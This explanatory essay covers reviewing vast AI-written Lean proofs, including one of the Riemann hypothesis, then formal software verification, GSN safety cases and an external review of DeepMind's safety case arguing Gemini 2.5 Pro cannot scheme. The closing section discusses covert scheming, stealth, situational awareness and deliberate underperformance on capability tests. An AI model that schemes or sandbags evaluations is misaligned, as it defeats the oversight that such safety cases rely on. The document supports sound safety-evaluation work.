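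Alpöge couldn't have tailored the statement to his proof, because he didn't write it. A contributor to Mathlib added a formal version years earlier, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes it. Experts in Lean and number theory have vetted it since. The Lean and Mathlib communities put it in a separate file that relies only on Mathlib, then used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matches that statement.

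The name `riemannZeta` could still, in principle, refer to the wrong function. The same change to Mathlib included proofs that the function is smooth everywhere except at 1 and that it equals the familiar sum when the real part of s is greater than 1. Only one function has both properties, so a mathematician can be sure it's the right one without reading how Mathlib defines it. According to HeadTopics, Sutherland also tested whether the theorem implies other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

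People therefore had to check only one line and a few facts about a function that number theorists know extremely well. Few programs have a specification this short, or one that so many experts examined before anyone tried to meet it.

### Making the proof readable

Alpöge's note, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, outlines the argument. In 1969, Sergei Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, using a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge looked for a substitute in a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge predicts in the note that other people will simplify the argument enormously.

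This outline is the top layer of a layered summary, and on 20 November there was nothing between it and the 17 million lines. It may also have been unreliable. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge admitted in a footnote that he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his account of them came from a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense". He relied on the Lean code to settle any doubt. The code does settle whether the theorem is true, but the outline can still be badly wrong about how the proof works.

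An interactive map on the Bosnadev website lets people explore the files. MeteoWeb's *Ipotesi di Riemann e intelligenza artificiale* (2026) calls the map invaluable for finding one's way around the proof, but attributes it only to unnamed "scholars" and doesn't explain what its links represent. The article also gives no example of anything someone learned from the map. There is no good evidence yet that it has helped anyone understand the proof.

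A map of the proof would probably not help much. The proof has about 21 times as many files as Mathlib, whose map was far too large to take in. If the links show which files import which, they will also greatly overstate how much the files depend on each other, as they do in Mathlib. Much of the code may be irrelevant to the argument, and a complete map would include that code too. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes a post in which Alpöge called the code "full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

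Cutting unnecessary material has been more productive. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions of the proof on 25 November, made with Claude's help. Both prove the same results as the original, including a generalised form of the hypothesis. Rubinstein announced the next day that he had checked the compact version and found no errors.

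| Version | Lines of Lean | Hours at 300 lines an hour | Forty-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17,374,000 | 57,900 | 1,450 |
| Written for readability | 300,000 | 1,000 | 25 |
| Compact | 76,000 | 250 | 6 |

The times give only a rough sense of scale, since following a difficult mathematical argument takes far longer than reading the same number of lines of ordinary code. But the compact version is less than half a per cent as long as the original, and one person could at least read all of it. Unlike a summary, it can't have lost a necessary step, because the checkers confirm that it proves the same theorems.

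The version for readers is about four times as long as the compact one, presumably because explaining a step takes more room than justifying it to a computer. Neither is written in the language that mathematicians normally use. Rubinstein has been writing an account that is, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, but no kernel can check it because it is in English. The second draft, dated 22 November, has 265 pages and is unfinished because several intermediate results still lack proofs that a person could readily follow.

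(Readers may have come across a much larger figure. Alpöge wrote that a full written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and many outlets repeated it. He later apologised and explained that it was a joke.)

### Blueprints

In many large Lean projects, people write a *blueprint* before they write the code. It breaks the proof into definitions and smaller results, written in ordinary mathematical language. They declare which results each one relies on, and software turns these declarations into a map called a dependency graph. Colours usually show which results are already proved in Lean and which are ready to start. As Hartnett describes in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*, an automatic checker lets people solve the pieces separately and combine them without worrying that one of them is wrong.

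Take the theorem that there are infinitely many primes, or in other words that for any whole number N there is a prime larger than N. A blueprint might have three boxes:

- *A.* Every whole number above 1 has a prime divisor.
- *B.* No whole number above 1 divides both N! and N! + 1, where N! means 1 × 2 × … × N.
- *Theorem.* Some prime is larger than N. This uses A and B.

A implies that N! + 1 has a prime divisor. If that prime were N or smaller, it would also divide N!, which B rules out. So the prime is larger than N. The graph has two arrows, and anyone who can read the boxes can more or less reconstruct the proof. In a map extracted from the finished Lean code, A and B would be hard to find among the links Lean inserts automatically.

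To write a blueprint, someone has to understand the argument well enough to decide what its main steps are. Software can extract a map without anyone understanding it. But the extracted links are the ones actually in the code, while a blueprint's links are what its writers believe, and they can forget one or fail to update the graph when the code changes. The software also can't confirm that the English description of a result matches the Lean version. Comparing a blueprint with the extracted map, as a reflexion model does for a program, would catch some of these mistakes.

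A person can also write a blueprint after an AI has found an argument but before anyone has formalised it. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) reports that Joris Roos did this for one of the results OpenAI released in October, working from a blueprint based on OpenAI's argument. For the Riemann hypothesis, the code came first, so people now have to recover a plan from it. Rubinstein's draft is the closest to a blueprint so far.

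Size alone doesn't make a proof incomprehensible. The Next Web reports that Claude also formalised Fermat's Last Theorem this year, in about 13 million lines, which is again more than anyone can read. But the Lean proof follows an explanation that Darmon, Diamond and Taylor published in 1995, so mathematicians had a readable version of the argument decades before the code existed. When Buzzard examined the Lean version, he was looking for cheating and didn't need the code to understand why the theorem is true.

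### From theorems to programs

Lean began as a Microsoft project for proving software correct, and people can still use it for that. This is *formal verification*, in which a computer checks a proof that a program meets its specification. Unlike tests, such a proof can cover every possible input.

Suppose the online shop wants to rule out double refunds. It might require that, for every order and at every moment,

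total refunded ≤ total paid

If the proof covers requests that arrive at the same time, it will catch the double refund from two nearly simultaneous clicks, even if no reviewer thought of that case. This is an advantage over tests and human review, which can easily miss bugs that depend on timing.

However, a program that refuses every refund also meets this requirement. The shop must add that customers with a valid claim get their money, and then define a valid claim. Perhaps orders more than a year old get store credit, a customer who returns one of three items gets part of the delivery charge back, and the law in one country gives people longer to change their minds. Business rules are full of exceptions like these, and regulations change, which is why MeteoWeb considers business software much harder to specify than a theorem about primes. The finished specification might be almost as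 hard to review as the code.

A proof also depends on assumptions about things outside the program. Suppose the payment company makes a refund but its confirmation gets lost, so the shop's program sends the request again. If the specification assumes that no confirmation means no refund, the customer gets refunded twice even though the proof is valid.

Even good tests establish less than this. In a March 2026 study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, maintainers of open-source projects judged patches written by coding agents. All the patches had passed the automatic tests, but the maintainers would have rejected about half. Maintainers can reject a patch because it doesn't solve the problem, breaks something the tests don't cover, or would make the project harder to maintain. The last isn't a bug, and no ordinary test would detect it.

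The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the study doesn't reliably show how often maintainers would reject a current model's work. It is better evidence about the limits of tests. A more capable agent may pass the same tests with better code, but the tests still won't distinguish its patches from the ones the maintainers rejected. A formal proof wouldn't necessarily distinguish them either, unless somebody had specified what makes code easy to maintain.

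### The case for not reading

Some people think that once the specification is right, reading the rest is a waste of time. They have good support from mathematics, where human reading has sometimes failed to certify a result. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. According to Xataka, twelve referees spent four years on it and would say only that they were 99% certain. Hales then organised a machine-checked version, which took until 2014.

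Reading AI-written mathematics is riskier still, because it can look convincing when it's wrong. The link blog Skybrian quotes a mathematician who read an AI-written document and missed a mistake that another AI later exposed. When a colleague sent him a new 12-page document in July 2026, he refused to read it and asked for a Lean proof, which he had four hours later. Leonardo de Moura (2025), who created Lean, argues that checking every step by machine removes guesswork and lets people trust work by strangers.

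To use a certified theorem, a person only has to understand its statement. For years, large parts of number theory and some results in computing had depended on the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Those results now hold unconditionally, and their authors didn't have to read Alpöge's code. People are using other AI-made proofs in the same way. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* mentions Murphy, who proved new theorems in Lean by building on a result about the zeta function that OpenAI had formalised.

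Programmers already treat libraries this way, and a proof gives them a better reason to. A certificate also makes it safe to replace the work completely. Sernau's team threw out more than 99% of the original proof, and nobody has to trust their judgement about what to keep. With a complete specification, a software team could let an agent rewrite a program just as drastically and accept any version that passed the check. This strengthens the plan to keep the specifications and tests and regenerate the code, because a new version couldn't pass just because the tests missed something.

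All of this assumes a sound specification, and the experiment with one-line assertions showed that people aren't very good at recognising one. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is trustworthy because experts had years to examine it and could test it against a great deal of established mathematics. A software specification, such as a shop's refund rule, may get much less scrutiny, perhaps only ten minutes of discussion in a meeting.

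### Choosing, maintaining and extending

Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so learning that it's true changed few minds. They wanted a proof largely for the ideas it would contain. Terence Tao explained in March that problems like this are valuable partly because solving them should require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between existing kinds (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University complained that the proof doesn't answer "why?", and Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release the proof without fully understanding it (both in The Algorithmic Bridge, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

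Conrad's complaint seems too harsh, since publishing the code allowed Sernau, Rubinstein and others to start work on it. Alpöge also acknowledged that he was presenting a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But Radziwiłł is right that certification didn't supply what he was looking for. A shop owner, by contrast, wants refunds to work and may never care why they do, at least until she wants to change something.

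Changing a certified result usually requires looking inside its proof. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* notes that Sela Navot and Jeroen Zuiddam each extended OpenAI's bound on how quickly a computer can multiply tables of complex numbers to other number systems. The original theorem alone doesn't show whether such an extension is possible, because that depends on whether some step of the proof uses a property that only complex numbers have. An AI could search for such a step, and a kernel could certify the extended result, but somebody first has to think that the extension is worth trying.

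Mathematics and software differ most in maintenance. The definitions and theorems in one version of Lean could break in the next, and for years people had to keep updating their libraries, as the blog Computational Complexity (2026) describes in a review of a book on Lean's history. Updating 17 million lines would be a serious chore, but the theorem wouldn't be at risk, because anyone can keep the old version of Lean or the exported file and run the check again.

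A shop can't freeze its software. Its payment company will change how refunds work, or a new law will give customers an extra week to claim a refund, and the old certificate will then cover a requirement that nobody wants any more. To write the new specification well, someone needs to know how the present rules fit together, including why old orders get store credit and what else depends on that. A proof that the program meets the old specification doesn't contain this knowledge, which Naur called the theory of a program.

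They may not need to know how the code implements those rules. If an agent can produce both the new program and a proof, a team could review only the specification and its assumptions, which would save a lot of work. The Riemann hypothesis example is encouraging, but it was a single fixed target with a one-line statement, so it isn't evidence that this would work for a team whose requirements change every month.

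## How is a safety argument drawn as a map, and how is it reviewed?

Engineers draw a safety argument as a map that shows what each claim relies on, because these arguments are long and a person has to judge whether each step is strong enough. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) notes that the safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and cite nearly 400 supporting documents. The steps need human judgment because they rarely follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, as the steps of a proof checked by Lean do. Tests, for example, can support the claim that a system is safe but can't prove it.

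### One argument in two notations

Suppose a clinic wants to release an AI assistant that tells patients how to take their medicines. A separate program, the filter, reads every answer and blocks any dose above the safe limit. The most popular way to draw an argument for the release is *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. Written as an outline, the clinic's argument might look like this:

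```
G1  The assistant is acceptably safe to release at the clinic
|     C1 (context): it answers questions about 20 common medicines
|     A1 (assumption): every user is an adult
+-- S1  Either of two safeguards is enough to prevent an unsafe dose
    |     A2 (assumption): nobody can switch the filter off
    +-- G2  The assistant doesn't recommend unsafe doses
    |   +-- Sn1  Results of the March test
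    +-- G3  The filter blocks any unsafe dose the assistant recommends
        +-- Sn1  Results of the March test
```

Each kind of item in the diagram has its own shape. The claims, which GSN calls *goals*, are rectangles. S1 is a *strategy*, a parallelogram that explains how the claims below it support the one above. Sn1 is a *solution*, a circle that refers to a piece of evidence. The context limits the top claim to a particular use, and the assumptions are statements the author makes without support. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines these shapes and the arrows that may connect them. It also uses a hollow diamond to mark claims that still need support, and it forbids loops, in which a claim would end up supporting itself.

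The main alternative to GSN is *Claims-Arguments-Evidence* (CAE), which has fewer kinds of item. Adelard, the company that developed CAE, defines a claim on its page *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* as a statement that someone can assess as true or false. In CAE, G1, G2 and G3 would be claims, S1 would be an argument, and the March test would be evidence. A1 and A2 would be claims marked as assumptions, which the extended version of CAE in Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (2024) allows. Wei, Kelly and colleagues (2019), who originated GSN, favour it in *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* because it divides arguments more finely and can split a large one into modules. For an argument as small as the clinic's, the choice makes little difference.

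### Two branches, one test

The outline lists the March test twice because an item in an outline can sit under only one heading. A GSN diagram would show the test once, as a circle with arrows leading to it from both G2 and G3. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) contrasts this kind of graph with the tree structure of early safety cases and CAE. Shared evidence can be even harder to notice in prose than in a tree. The chapter on the assistant might cite "the March test" and the chapter on the filter, forty pages later, might cite "our clinical evaluation", and few readers would realise that these are the same test.

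The sharing matters because the clinic is relying on the filter to work when the assistant fails. Suppose that G2 and G3 each have a 10% chance of being false. The chance that both are false is:

P(both false) = P(G2 false) × P(G3 false, given that G2 is false)

If the failures are independent, this is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If both claims rest on the same test and fail together, the second factor is 1 and the result is 10%, so the second branch adds nothing. The true figure will often be between these two. For example, if G3 is false in 40% of the cases where G2 is false, the result is 4%.

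Both claims could fail together. Many cold remedies contain paracetamol, so a patient who takes one along with paracetamol tablets can get a dangerous amount, even though each dose is below its own limit. Suppose the assistant and the filter both consider only one medicine at a time, and every question in the March test involved only one medicine. The assistant could then answer every question correctly, and the filter could block every excessive dose in the test, without anyone discovering the problem.

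The arrows alone don't show how much harm the sharing does. In GSN, the arrows below G1 assert that G2 and G3 together are enough to establish it, and only the wording of S1 tells the reader that either would do. If the clinic needed both claims to be true, perhaps because they covered different dangers, sharing would actually make a failure less likely:

| Chance that the argument for G1 fails | Failures independent | Failures always together |
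|---|---|---|
| Either claim is enough | 1% | 10% |
| Both claims are needed | 19% | 10% |

A stronger argument would use different kinds of evidence for the two branches. In a small example by Yuan and Kelly, one branch uses formal analysis to show that a hazard can't occur, and the other reports that extensive testing never produced it. But evidence in separate circles on a map isn't necessarily independent. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that two pieces of evidence may start from the same flawed model of the system. If the clinic added a formal proof that the filter enforces the limit for each medicine, the map would have two circles, but the proof wouldn't make the patient with a cold any safer.

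### Modules and collapsible levels

Unlike the clinic's map, a map of a 500-page safety case doesn't fit on a page. One remedy is to divide the argument into modules. The company that makes the filter could keep its own argument in a module and publish only the claim that the filter blocks unsafe doses. The clinic's argument would then refer to that claim without repeating its support. Another diagram, the *architecture view*, shows only the modules and merges all the links between any two of them into one, as dependency maps of code do.

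Modules can appear to fit together even when their claims don't match. In an example from the GSN standard, one module relies on a claim holding seven days a week, but the module that supplies the claim supports it only for Monday to Friday. Someone therefore has to compare the contexts and assumptions of both modules, including any that apply from higher up in the argument. This comparison could reveal the clinic's problem if the filter's maker had argued only about patients taking a single medicine and had published that limit. Companies can also use modules to keep their reasoning secret, so that the reviewer sees a claim but not the argument for it.

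*Hierarchical Safety Cases* offers another remedy, letting the reader view a GSN argument at different levels of detail. A reader could collapse everything below G3 into a single item, check how the main branches fit together, then open G3 again. Like a fisheye view of code, this hides text without rewriting it. Denney, Pai and Whiteside, in *Formal Foundations for Hierarchical Safety Cases*, explain that whole-system arguments are hard to understand partly because they gather so much material, including hazard analyses, test results and formal proofs. Denney and Pai (2022), in *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development*, describe AdvoCATE, a tool with collapsible levels, which they and their colleagues have used on real unmanned aircraft projects.

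However, if a reader collapses both of the clinic's branches, the test they share is hidden and the branches look independent. A tool could avoid this by showing a link between any two collapsed branches that share evidence. Without such a link, reviewers should check the full map for shared evidence before they rely on the short one.

### The review, step by step

In 2007, Tim Kelly of the University of York published a sequence of steps for reviewing these arguments, and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group later included it in the GSN standard. The first step is to understand the argument by finding its claims, strategies, assumptions and evidence. This should take little effort with a GSN diagram, but it can take a lot of work when the argument is in prose. The standard calls that work "industrial archaeology" and says that whole rounds of comments can be about presentation.

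Next, the reviewer checks the argument's form, looking for loops, claims with no support and evidence with no clear role. Software can do some of this. The clinic's argument would pass because every claim has some support. This check certifies only that the diagram follows the rules, not that the assistant is safe.

The third step is to check whether the author has explained enough for the reviewer to judge the argument. The clinic hasn't, because G2 goes directly from a broad claim to a set of test results, and the clinic doesn't explain what counted as an unsafe dose or how many errors it would have accepted. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, found a similar gap in a published argument about AI, which linked evidence directly to the claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no reasoning in between. The reviewer should also ask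 the clinic to add to S1 the assumption that the two safeguards fail independently, because whoever has to write it down may well start to doubt it.

The reviewer then tries to defeat the argument by asking whether the support is strong enough even if all of it is true. For example, the reviewer checks whether the test covered all 20 medicines, and whether the clinic tested the version of the assistant it is about to release or an earlier one. The reviewer also checks whether the context makes the claim so narrow that it is useless, like the standard's example of a system that is "safe on Tuesdays". Finally, the reviewer should obtain the evidence itself and confirm that it supports what the argument claims.

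The order makes sense, because a reviewer has to understand an argument before criticising it. But the later steps are harder and need more knowledge of the subject. A reviewer short of time could finish the easy checks, comment on labels and missing explanations, and never reach the step most likely to protect a patient.

### Defeaters

The standard describes two ways to challenge an argument. A *rebuttal* is evidence for the opposite conclusion, such as a record of the assistant recommending an overdose. *Undercutting* shows that the conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence, even if the evidence is correct. For example, a driver travelling at 80 miles an hour seems to be breaking the speed limit, but that conclusion doesn't follow if the road is private. The paracetamol problem undercuts G2 in the same way, because G2 can be false even if every result of the March test is correct.

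Undercutting is hard because the important fact is often missing from the document. The clinic's map doesn't mention cold remedies, so the reviewer has to know about them already. Reviewers also have no natural place to stop, since someone can always imagine another exception. The standard advises them to use judgement about which exceptions to pursue.

In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) argue that teams record defeaters too haphazardly for anyone else to review them. They drew on 46 papers to identify 16 things a record should contain, then designed a one-page form to hold them. The team writes down which claim the defeater affects, why it matters, who found it, and when and where it arises. They also write down how they will deal with it, how well that is likely to work, and what risk will remain.

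The main example is a drone that flies beyond its pilot's sight. The claim is that the drone reliably detects nearby hazards in the air, using radar, cameras and radio signals from other aircraft. Its safety argument assumes that combining several sensors makes detection more reliable. But if the sensors are badly calibrated, combining them can amplify their shared errors, and the drone may alternate between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. According to the card, this happened in 15 of 100 test missions. The drone's designers made much the same mistake as the clinic by counting on safeguards that could fail together.

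The card's proposed remedy is to keep the camera from pointing too close to the sun. According to the card, some drones can't do this, and a risk of missing other aircraft remains. The card also lists radar clutter and partly blocked views as causes, and the remedy wouldn't fix either. The form is useful here because it puts the causes and the remedy on the same page, so a reader can see that the remedy doesn't address every cause.

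Gohar and colleagues haven't yet tested whether the cards help reviewers. They found that filling them in forces people to be specific, since several defeaters in the literature amount to little more than "Unless it doesn't work." They also warn that a team could choose its defeaters strategically. The clinic, for example, could fill in twenty cards about spelling mistakes and slow replies, resolve them all, and appear thorough without considering what happens when a patient takes two medicines.

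### Language models as reviewers

AI models could take on some of this work. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review four published arguments, including one for a pump that delivers painkillers. The arguments were small by industrial standards; the largest in the collection had only 76 items. The researchers converted each diagram to structured text and asked each model for a separate review on each of Kelly's first four steps. They tried three kinds of instructions and ran each combination five times, which produced 960 reviews.

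One of the researchers then scored every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on three qualities. The scores below are for reviews written with the most detailed instructions, which gave the steps to follow and an example of a human review. The first three columns are averages across the four review steps.

| Model | Informative | Coherent (free of invented content) | Useful | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
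| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 1.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 2.19 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 2.49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 2.53 |

With minimal instructions, the overall scores were much worse, ranging from 2.92 to 3.59. But the overall scores overstate how well the models did. The detailed instructions required the models to name each problem, describe it and suggest a fix, so it isn't surprising that the reviews were informative. Usefulness matters more to someone who has to act on a review, and every model did worst on it.

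DeepSeek-R1's reviews were most useful on the argument's form, where they scored 1.9 (lower is better), compared with about 3 on the other steps. But ordinary software can check form more reliably. The models sometimes overlooked claims that lacked support and missed some duplicate labels. In the argument for the pump, two different claims were labeled G3 and only one lacked support, but Gemini reported that both did. The models also flagged cited documents that they hadn't been given, which is fair in a review but doesn't help an author who has the documents.

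They could also produce more interesting criticisms. In an argument about a self-driving system, DeepSeek-R1 identified two claims that relied on the same testing logs and would both be weakened if the logs weren't comprehensive enough. A human reviewer would need to make the same kind of observation about the clinic's March test.

The models also graded the arguments themselves. Their average grades were fairly similar, around the middle of the scale, but they disagreed about which arguments were better. Yu and colleagues measured agreement with *Fleiss' kappa*, a version of kappa for more than two raters, where zero again means agreement no better than chance. Nine of the 12 values were below zero, and the highest was 0.15. A team shouldn't accept or reject a safety case because of a grade like this.

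There was no agreed list of the flaws in each argument, so the study can't show what share of them the models found. The scores are also subjective because one person gave them, though a colleague helped set the scoring rules. Current models are far more capable than these four and would probably invent less. They would still need the supporting documents, and someone would still need to check whether their objections are right.

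### Do diagrams help reviewers?

Wei and colleagues report that companies using GSN understand their safety arguments better and reach agreement sooner. The researchers say that prose is ambiguous and that its cross-references interrupt the argument. This is plausible, but it comes from GSN's inventors, who cite no experiment.

There seems to be no published experiment that gives reviewers the same safety argument as a diagram and as prose, then counts the flaws they find in each. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, describes an experiment on whether the notation influences an argument's structure. That experiment concerns how people write safety cases, and the notation could change an argument's structure without helping reviewers judge it.

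The closest evidence comes from computer security, where people also use both diagrams and tables to show how threats, weaknesses and protections are connected. In two studies, 69 and 83 students had to extract information from a diagram or a table. *Model comprehension for security risk assessment* reports that tables worked better for simple questions and sometimes for complex ones. The studies tested looking things up, which tables are well suited to, so they don't show which format would help someone notice that two branches share a test. But they give reason to doubt that a diagram is always easier to understand.

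Practitioners had mixed feelings too. Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, interviewed nine people who worked with safety cases for cars, trains, aircraft and medical devices. The interviewees rated better communication at 3.86 out of 5 for importance, and being easy to engage with at 3.14, the lowest of the four benefits they rated. Their biggest difficulty was navigating and understanding large safety cases, especially as diagrams. Five of the nine recommended combining diagrams with text and tables. One safety analyst used GSN only in small amounts, with text around each diagram explaining its purpose. That seems sensible given how little evidence there is.

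### When a tidy diagram passes for a sound argument

The clinic's diagram is neat and follows every rule of GSN. Each claim has a box beneath it, so a reader could easily conclude that the clinic has covered everything. BlackBerry QNX, which sells software for safety-critical systems, argued in 2019 that GSN may encourage confirmation bias, because the analyst sets out to find an argument that the system is safe. It cites the Nimrod Review to illustrate how dangerous that attitude can be.

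In September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case should have exposed the danger but had become a paperwork exercise. The people responsible for the safety case had largely assumed that an aircraft with more than 30 years of service must be safe, and had left many hazards unresolved.

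The Nimrod case is strong evidence that a finished safety case can give false reassurance. It is weaker evidence against diagrams, since people who assume an aircraft is safe can write a bad argument in any format. Nobody has run an anonymous test of whether a notation makes such an assumption easier to spot.

Defenders of GSN reply that it was never meant to settle whether an argument is sound. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group says so explicitly and recommends challenging an argument both while writing it and when approving it. BlackBerry QNX had also complained that GSN had few ways to express doubt. The 2021 version of the standard partly addresses this with symbols for challenging a claim and for marking it as defeated. Bloomfield and Rushby go further by making defeaters one of the basic parts of a safety case.

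*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), by contrast, argues that the existing notations are good enough, and that safety cases do little for safety when teams write them afterwards to satisfy a requirement. Feakins and colleagues apply this criticism to AI. In their view, many safety arguments for advanced AI rest on the developer finding nothing wrong with a system in tests just before release. They contrast this with aviation, where test flights matter but confidence in an aircraft also comes from decisions that engineers made throughout its design.

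They are more dismissive of a proposal to review a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. They object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases. These are weak arguments against having both. A second team whose job was to show that the clinic's assistant could harm someone would have a good reason to ask about cold remedies.

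Their point about design is more persuasive. A reviewer can check for it by looking on the map for claims about how the developers built the system, and the clinic's map has none. If the clinic had begun its safety case before building the assistant, it might have asked why the assistant needed to work out doses at all. The assistant could have quoted the official leaflet instead and referred anyone taking a second medicine to a pharmacist.

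## What happened when outsiders reviewed AI developers' safety arguments?

In April 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and four colleagues published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They had reviewed a real AI safety argument, following steps much like Kelly's. Google DeepMind had argued in May 2025 that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend.

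### DeepMind's argument and its reviewers

DeepMind had drawn its argument as a diagram, which is simplified in the outline below. "Misaligned" means having goals the developers didn't intend. The numbers on the right show how many defeaters the reviewers later marked on each claim or its support.

```
C1  Model X in deployment Y could not cause severe harm,
|   even if misaligned                                  (1)
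+-- C1.1  To cause severe harm, it would need both
|   |     of these abilities:                           (3)
|   +-- C1.1.1  Stealth equal to the best humans        (6)
|   +-- C1.1.2  Basic situational awareness             (2)
+-- C1.2  It lacks at least one of them
    +-- C1.2.1  It lacks the stealth (5 tests)          (4)
    +-- C1.2.2  It lacks the awareness (11 tests)       (4)
```

Situational awareness here means knowing and using relevant facts, such as being an AI that a company has put to work on the company's own code. If a model needs both abilities to cause severe harm, lacking either one prevents it from doing so. Gemini did poorly on tests of both, and either weakness would have been enough to prevent severe harm, much as either safeguard at the clinic was supposed to be enough.

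The reviewers worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. Together they knew about safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. Robin Bloomfield helped create Assurance 2.0, the method the reviewers used, so their opinion that it worked well isn't independent.

The reviewers had little information beyond what DeepMind had published: the paper containing the argument, a summary of the model's test results, and the company's general safety policy. They had no internal risk assessments, and no details of which staff would use the model or how anyone would supervise it. DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end.

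Each reviewer first read the paper alone and wrote down any doubts, so that nobody would just adopt the group's opinion. The team then examined the argument's scope and form. Two people each took one branch, searched every claim and inference in it for defeaters, and then criticised each other's work. The team labelled each defeater with the number of the claim it challenged and marked it on the diagram.

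The team also read the sources that DeepMind had cited, looked for counterexamples and worked out for themselves how an AI model inside the company might cause harm. They wrote three *counter-cases*, which are structured arguments that a safety case doesn't justify its conclusion. Two members tried a formal method for weighing evidence, in which they estimated how much more likely each test result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They found that the exercise helped them think but that its output was of little direct use.

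Barrett and colleagues spent some of the four person-months supplying what the paper lacked, such as a description of the whole system that the claim was about. They write that they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material if they had been in closer contact with DeepMind.

### What the reviewers found

The finished map had 20 defeaters, half of which DeepMind had already mentioned in its paper. The reviewers objected that DeepMind had neither answered those nor explained why the remaining risk was acceptable.

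Even when a doubt is already known, marking it on the map shows which claims it threatens. DeepMind itself had noted that Gemini might have done badly because the testers didn't get the best out of it or because it underperformed deliberately, rather than because it lacked the ability. This defeater appears under both C1.2.1 and C1.2.2, so a single problem could undermine both branches, as with the clinic's March test.

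The top claim was incomplete. It referred to "model X" and "deployment Y" without defining them, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether the deployment covered DeepMind or all of Google, with its 185,000 employees. The claim also ruled out severe harm of any kind, while the rest of the paper was about harm through scheming. Barrett and colleagues understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad wording on purpose, because it assumed human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The argument then needed to support that assumption.

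DeepMind supported it with the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The diagram labels the evidence for this claim "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph comparing AI models with human employees.

They also found counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither required stealth, so they refute the claim as DeepMind worded it. But both were accidents, so they are weaker evidence about how much stealth a deliberate saboteur would need.

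The paper didn't define "severe harm" either, so the reviewers defined it themselves as more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. By that definition, Knight Capital's loss wasn't severe. A reviewer can't tell whether a counterexample counts until someone defines the terms.

Several inferences had no stated justification, and in places DeepMind attached evidence directly to a claim without explaining why it supported the claim. Faults like these are easy to see on a map, but others took more than a map to find:

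| Fault | What a reviewer needed to find it |
|---|---|
| The top claim doesn't identify the model or the deployment | The map |
| Evidence leads straight to a claim with no explanation | The map |
| The top claim is broader than the argument | The map and the paper |
| "Threat modelling and examples" refers to neither | The map and the paper |
| A source cited for "expert consensus" also describes failures that need no situational awareness | The cited source |
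| Ordinary oversight has failed to prevent huge losses | Knowledge of other industries |
| Nine of the 11 awareness tests check for the same ability | The test descriptions and knowledge of AI |
| The tests mostly cover the model alone, without the tools and memory it would have at work | Knowledge of how companies use AI |

The faults near the bottom of the table are the most serious. The reviewers counted about three distinct tests among the eleven, so a map showing all eleven would make the evidence look stronger than it is. They also thought only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support. Overall, they judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini couldn't do these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use.

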